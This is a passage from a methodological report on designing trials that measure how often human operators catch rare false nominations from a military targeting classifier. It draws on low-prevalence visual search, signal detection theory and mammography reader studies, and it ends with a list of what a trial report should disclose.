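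The same problem arises with images. If 81 operators all judge one picture of a school bus, the evaluator learns only how often people miss that school bus. Showing the same person a picture twice may also add little, because some misses are likely to recur. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) calls these misses deterministic and distinguishes them from misses due to bad luck. According to *Errors in visual search*, misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely due to luck, but more misses are deterministic when targets are hard to see. A trial therefore needs many operators and many different false nominations, and its margin of error should allow for variation in both.

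### Many operators with one or two errors each

The most direct design gives each operator a realistic stream of nominations with only one or two errors. The naval experiment on near-perfect automation showed that this is practical by presenting one false alarm to each of 73 people, in sessions totaling about 49 hours.

Operators need a run-in before the error appears, to get used to how often the machine is wrong. Becker and colleagues began each condition of their first letter-search experiment with 50 practice displays at the real prevalence of 10%, without feedback, so that students could adjust how long they searched and how much evidence they wanted. Fifty is also close to the four dozen trials over which people seem to judge prevalence. But the airport screeners' criterion took 20 minutes to settle, which would be about 60 nominations at 20 seconds each, so 50 is probably the minimum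 for a targeting trial.

At 1% error prevalence, each operator might check 50 nominations as a run-in and then another 100, with one false nomination placed at random among the 100. This would take 50 minutes per operator, or about 68 hours for 81 operators. Different operators should see different false nominations. Some should see two errors and some none, because people who expect exactly one will stop checking once they have found it.

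When a trial uses a realistic error rate, some operators should see errors during the run-in. At a 1% error rate, about 40% of operators would see at least one false nomination in their first 50. Removing those errors would make the machine seem more reliable than it is.

At 0.1% prevalence, an operator checks about 1,000 nominations per error, which takes more than five and a half hours. A trial could shorten this by placing the error after about 200 correct nominations, so that 81 operators would need about 90 hours in total instead of 450. If people judge prevalence from their last few dozen nominations, an operator who has just seen 200 correct ones should be in much the same state of mind as one who has seen 1,000. But the shorter trial can't reproduce habits that build up over months. Recruiting operators who have just come from weeks of ordinary work with the classifier would help,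 though a command may struggle to release 81 of them.

Errors that come after an operator's first catch need separate analysis. Students in the life-support experiment who had seen one early failure were much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis, and an operator who has just caught a false nomination will probably check the next ones more carefully. If a trial gives each operator ten errors and reports the average catch rate, most of the results will come from operators who already know the machine has failed that day.

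Dropping every error after an operator's first catch creates the opposite bias, because only operators who miss the first error contribute a second result. In the example with miss rates of 10% and 50%, giving everyone two errors and analysing them this way would produce an estimate of about 33% instead of 30%. The simplest solution is to estimate the miss rate from each operator's first error and report later errors separately, with the number of nominations since the last catch. The later results are useful because, at 1% error prevalence, operators in the field will sometimes have caught an error an hour earlier, and commanders need to know how long the extra caution lasts.

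### Several error rates and a fitted curve

Evaluators can save time by testing at error rates that are easy to measure, such as 50% and 10%, and extending the trend to 1%. With 200 false nominations at each rate, operators would check 2,400 nominations in about 13 hours.

The miss rate predicted for a lower prevalence depends on the shape of the curve. In the 2005 tool search, volunteers missed 7% of tools at 50% prevalence and 16% at 10%. A logarithmic curve through those two points predicts 29% at 1% prevalence, close to the 30% that volunteers actually missed. A straight line through them predicts 18%. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the gap is wider at 0.1% prevalence, where the logarithmic curve predicts 42% and the straight line still predicts 18%.

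Even if the curve is right, extending it magnifies chance errors in the measurements. With 200 false nominations at each measured rate, the logarithmic prediction has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at 1% and 22 at 0.1%.

We can test such a prediction against real screening using the mammography study by Gallas and colleagues. Their images came from a large American trial in which radiologists screened women with both digital and film mammograms. Among women with dense breasts in that trial, 0.8% had cancer. Years later, Gallas and colleagues had other radiologists read sets of these images in which about 11%, 27% or 46% of cases had cancer. The third row below gives the result of extending a logarithmic curve from the highest and lowest of those rates down to 0.8%, and the last row gives the result of the original trial.

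| Share of women with cancer | Cancers missed, digital | Cancers missed, film | Healthy women recalled, digital | Healthy women recalled, film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6% | 25% | 23% | 47% | 45% |
| 10.6% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 41% |
| 0.8%, predicted by the curve | 44% | 45% | 25% | 34% |
| 0.8%, screening trial | 43% | 56% | 9% | 10% |

The prediction is almost exact for cancers missed on digital images but 11 points too low for film. It is far too high for healthy women called back for more tests, with both digital images and film. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists in the later study saw differently processed digital images or films more than ten years old, had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and knew that no patient's care depended on them. An evaluator who extends a curve from an office test to an operation would face similar differences.

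Evaluators have even less to guide them when prevalence is below 1%. The logarithmic curve for tools implies that misses rise by about 11 percentage points as prevalence falls from 1% to 0.15%. But the Association for Psychological Science reported that, in the airport-scanning game, detection rates differed by 65 points between items with prevalence above 1% and those below 0.15%. Differences between the items may explain part of that gap, but nobody could safely have predicted it from tests at 10% and 50% prevalence.

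Testing several error rates is still a good way to find out whether operators miss more errors as errors become rarer. To estimate the catch rate at 1%, evaluators should include at least one condition at or near 1%, even if it is small, and compare its result with the curve.

### An enriched session and a realistic one

Signal detection theory suggests another way to shorten the trial. Correct nominations are plentiful at any realistic error rate, so evaluators can easily measure how often operators wrongly reject them. If evaluators also know the operators' sensitivity, they can calculate the catch rate without waiting for many false nominations.

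Suppose that in an enriched session, with half of the nominations false, operators catch 89% of the false ones and wrongly reject 11% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity is 2.5. In a second session at the realistic error rate, they wrongly reject only 0.5% of the correct nominations. The definition of *d′* then gives

*z*(catch rate) = *d′* + *z*(false rejection rate) = 2.5 − 2.58 = −0.08,

which corresponds to a catch rate of 47%. Operators who missed 11% of errors in the enriched session would miss 53% in real use.

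If operators are all alike, 1,000 nominations in the enriched session and 4,000 correct ones in the realistic session give this prediction a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The two sessions take about 28 hours. Measuring a 53% miss rate directly with the same margin would require 96 errors, which would take 53 hours to collect if 1% of nominations were wrong and more than 500 hours if 0.1% were.

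The saving depends on two assumptions. One is that impressions of false and correct nominations have the same spread. In baggage search they apparently don't. As Sterchi and colleagues report, the averages in the 2007 experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues fitted a slope of about 0.6. The slope is *s*, the ratio of spreads introduced earlier. It determines how fast the catch rate falls when the false rejection rate falls:

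*z*(catch rate, realistic) = *z*(catch rate, enriched) + *s* × [*z*(false rejection rate, realistic) − *z*(false rejection rate, enriched)].

With the same measurements as before, different slopes give very different predictions:

| Slope (*s*) | Predicted share of false nominations missed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 32% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 1.2 | 63% |

Sterchi and colleagues advise researchers who don't know the slope to calculate sensitivity twice, using slopes of 0.5 and 1. An evaluator who did this would report that operators miss between 28% and 53% of errors. That range may still be too narrow, because the new American screeners had a lower *d′* when threats were rare, which implies a slope above 1 if their true sensitivity stayed the same.

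Evaluators can estimate the slope by asking operators to rate their confidence in each answer. Sterchi and colleagues did this with 124 airport screeners, using a scale from 1 to 5, and found an average slope of 0.54. Evaluators can also include fewer false nominations in the enriched session, such as 10% instead of 50%. Operators' criterion would then start closer to its realistic position, so an error in the assumed slope would matter less.

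The other assumption is that operators tell false nominations from correct ones equally well in the realistic and enriched sessions. Several experiments happen to include the measurements needed to test the whole method. In another experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, screeners examined some bags as they would at work and were told to pass others only if they recognised every object inside as harmless. For the 21 screeners who followed this cautious instruction, the table gives the misses predicted under normal instructions from their results under the cautious one. It also gives the same kind of prediction for the drivers and the Boston radiologists.

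| Experiment | Predicted misses, slope 1 | Predicted misses, slope 0.6 | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, threats familiar from training | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| Screeners, unfamiliar threats | 54% | 44% | 42% |
| Drivers with feedback, from 50% to 4% hazards | 47% | 34% | 40% |
| Radiologists, from the study session to the clinic | 17% | 15% | 30% |

For the screeners, a slope of 0.6 predicts the misses to within about two points. But all the bags in that experiment came from the same test, with threats in half of them, so the criterion changed without threats becoming rarer or more common. For the drivers, the actual figure lies between the two predictions.

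The method fails for the radiologists, the only group in the table whose misses come from real work. They missed about twice as many cancers in the clinic as either slope predicts. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the radiologists also seem to have had lower sensitivity during routine work, which a calculation based on the study session can't show.

Inattention could cause the same failure in targeting. Suppose operators in the realistic session examine only half of the nominations and confirm the rest without looking. If they wrongly reject 1% of the correct nominations they examine, their overall false rejection rate is 0.5%, as in the worked example. With a sensitivity of 2.5, they would catch 57% of the false nominations they examined but miss 72% of all false nominations, although the calculation predicts that they would miss 53%.

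Software that records which images operators open, and for how long, could reveal this kind of lapse. Evaluators should also check the calculation by placing some false nominations in the realistic session. Twenty would not give a precise catch rate, but if operators missed 16 instead of the predicted 11 or so, evaluators would have good reason to doubt the calculation.

### Errors hidden in routine exercises

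Operators who know they are being tested may behave differently. Evaluators can avoid much of this effect by hiding known false nominations in exercises that would take place anyway, much as the Boston researchers hid known cancers in a hospital's normal workload.

Inserting hidden errors takes little extra operator time, but collecting enough of them can take months. A cell that checks 70 nominations a day, with one inserted error per 100, would need about 116 working days to see 81 errors. At 1,000 nominations a day, it would need about eight working days. If evaluators inserted only one error per 1,000, the slower cell would need more than three years.

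Inserting errors also raises their prevalence, which the trial is supposed to leave unchanged. The insertions in Boston roughly tripled the share of cases with cancer. If a classifier already makes one error per 1,000 nominations and evaluators add another, error prevalence doubles. On the logarithmic curve for tools, the miss rate falls by about 13 percentage points when prevalence rises tenfold, so doubling prevalence would lower it by about 4 points. That bias is small compared with the margin of error in most trials. A trial that inserted errors as often as Becker and colleagues did to improve detection would no longer measure the catch rate for rare errors.

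When the goal is to measure the catch rate, evaluators should wait until the exercise ends to tell operators which nominations were false. Telling them immediately might help them learn, but it would also reveal the test and change how they judge the next nomination. Supervisors still need to stop a confirmed false nomination from reaching a firing unit, without letting the operator see that it was stopped.

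Real errors discovered during an exercise are also useful. Gallas and colleagues suggest that very large clinical studies could send rare cancer cases to additional radiologists, so that the result depends less on who happened to read each case first. A targeting exercise could likewise pass a newly discovered false nomination to operators in other cells as if it had just arrived, to measure how often people miss an error that the classifier really made.

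The main difficulty is knowing whether all the other nominations were correct. In a live operation, evaluators may never learn whether a rejected vehicle was a lawful target. In an exercise on a training range, they know what every vehicle is, so they can count false rejections as well as missed errors.

### What else must match the field

A realistic error rate won't produce a realistic catch rate if the rest of the trial differs from the job.

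Feedback after every answer tends to enlarge the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues recommend that laboratory studies match the feedback of the settings they represent. If operators in the field don't learn whether their answers were right, operators in a targeting trial shouldn't either. If commanders in the field complain about lost targets but never hear about missed errors, someone in the trial should also complain only about lost targets.

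Operators in the trial should also hear the same description of the classifier's reliability, word for word, as operators in the field. Expectations can change judgements even when the images stay the same. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists looked for signs of cancer on the same 47 chest X-rays, with clinical histories that suggested different chances of disease. As the title indicates, they reported too many abnormalities when they expected more disease. Telling operators that a trial will contain false nominations could make them suspicious in the same way.

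A briefing also can't replace the run-in. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a study of searches for explosive hazards, notes that people search differently depending on whether their expectations come from experience or instructions.

The mix of error types can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose operators catch 95% of tractors labelled as tanks but only 40% of civilian lorries labelled as military ones. A trial with equal numbers of both would give a catch rate of about 68%. If nine out of ten errors in real use were mislabelled lorries, operators would catch only about 46%. Jeremy Wolfe similarly told WBUR (2011) that the 30% miss rate in the Boston study did not measure how well the hospital's radiologists performed, because the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. The meaningful result was the difference between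 30% and 12%.

Evaluators should take false nominations from the classifier's own output. If they instead label random objects as targets, many of the errors will be too obvious, because a good classifier would never have nominated those objects. The errors that remain after a classifier improves may be the ones that look most like real targets. If 1% of nominations are wrong, evaluators must check about 8,100 of them to collect 81 real errors, but they can do this before the trial and without operators.

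### The case for enriched trials

Radiologists have debated these problems for decades, because cancer is rare in screening and clinical trials are expensive. The American trial that supplied the images for Gallas and colleagues enrolled 49,528 women to compare digital and film mammograms. Few manufacturers could afford such a trial for each new device, so they run reader studies instead, in which radiologists interpret a set of images where disease is far more common than usual. Manufacturers can use the results to support applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and employed seven of the nine researchers on the Gallas study.

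The argument for enrichment depends on what the study measures. Reader studies often use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen image with cancer a higher suspicion score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC describes how well radiologists rank cases, regardless of how high a score they require to call a patient back.

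Gallas and colleagues first asked radiologists whether they would recall each woman, then asked for a detailed score. As cancer prevalence rose from about 11% to 46%, the AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.72 for digital images and between 0.73 and 0.74 for film. But radiologists recalled more women, so they found more cancers and raised more false alarms. Gallas and colleagues describe similar results from David Gur and colleagues, who found no significant change in AUC across several levels of prevalence in studies from 2003, but reported in 2007 that radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted.

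Other radiology studies are less reassuring. In 1996, Thomas Egglin and Alvan Feinstein found that the AUC itself differed between groups in which 20% and 60% of patients had blood clots in the lungs. In 2008, Gur and colleagues found that mammographers performed differently in the clinic than in an enriched laboratory study. In 2012, Willis found that junior doctors' accuracy in reading X-rays may change with prevalence, probably because they adjust their threshold in response to earlier results. Willis warned that accuracy figures from clinical studies could mislead doctors who apply them in practice.

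Enrichment can therefore be reasonable for comparing two interfaces. If a new display raises operators' sensitivity from 2.0 to 2.5 when half of the nominations are false, it will probably also help when only 1% are false. The comparison is also quick. Gallas and colleagues recommend at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases per reader, with similar workloads for all readers, and an operator could check 40 nominations in under 15 minutes with each display.

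Such a comparison can still pick the wrong display. Suppose that operators wrongly reject 11% of correct nominations with both displays, and miss 11% of errors with display A and 13% with display B. Display A looks slightly better, and its AUC is also higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.95. But if the slope is 1 for display A and 0.6 for display B, then when operators wrongly reject only 0.5% of correct nominations, they miss 53% of errors with A and 37% with B. The AUC averages over all criteria, but operators of a reliable classifier use strict criteria, where few studies have measurements.

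A display could also affect attention over a long shift in ways that a short enriched test would not detect. One-click confirmation might work well while errors are frequent, but operators might start clicking out of habit when errors are rare. After an enriched comparison, evaluators should test the best-performing display at a realistic error rate before a command relies on it.

The mammography study also shows that realistic images and equipment matter in comparisons. In the original screening trial, the AUC for women with dense breasts was 0.78 with digital images and 0.68 with film, but film did slightly better in all five enriched studies. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to different image processing and statistical methods. Enrichment is an unlikely cause, since the AUC barely changed with prevalence in their own studies.

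An enriched trial does not justify an absolute claim, such as that operators catch 90% of false nominations. The AUC was stable in the same mammography studies, but radiologists missed 23% to 32% of cancers at the enriched rates, compared with 43% on digital images and 56% on film in the screening trial. Developers who want to publish a catch rate need to measure it at the realistic error rate or clearly label it as a prediction.

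### What a trial report should disclose

"Operators caught 70% of errors" is not enough for a commander to judge whether the figure applies to a particular unit. A report should give:

- the number of correct and false nominations each operator saw, and the error prevalence expected in the field
- the number of operators, their experience, and whether they had recently worked with the classifier
- the number of different false nominations, their types, and whether they came from the classifier's real output
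- the length of the run-in and the position of each error
- the results for each operator's first error, separate from those for errors after a catch
- the numbers of missed false nominations and false rejections, with margins that allow for differences between operators and between images
- the feedback operators received and the exact words of their briefing, including any reliability figure
- the time spent on each nomination, the images operators opened, and any other tasks they had to do
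- for a predicted catch rate, the formula or curve, the range of results under other plausible assumptions, and the lowest error prevalence that the evaluators actually tested.
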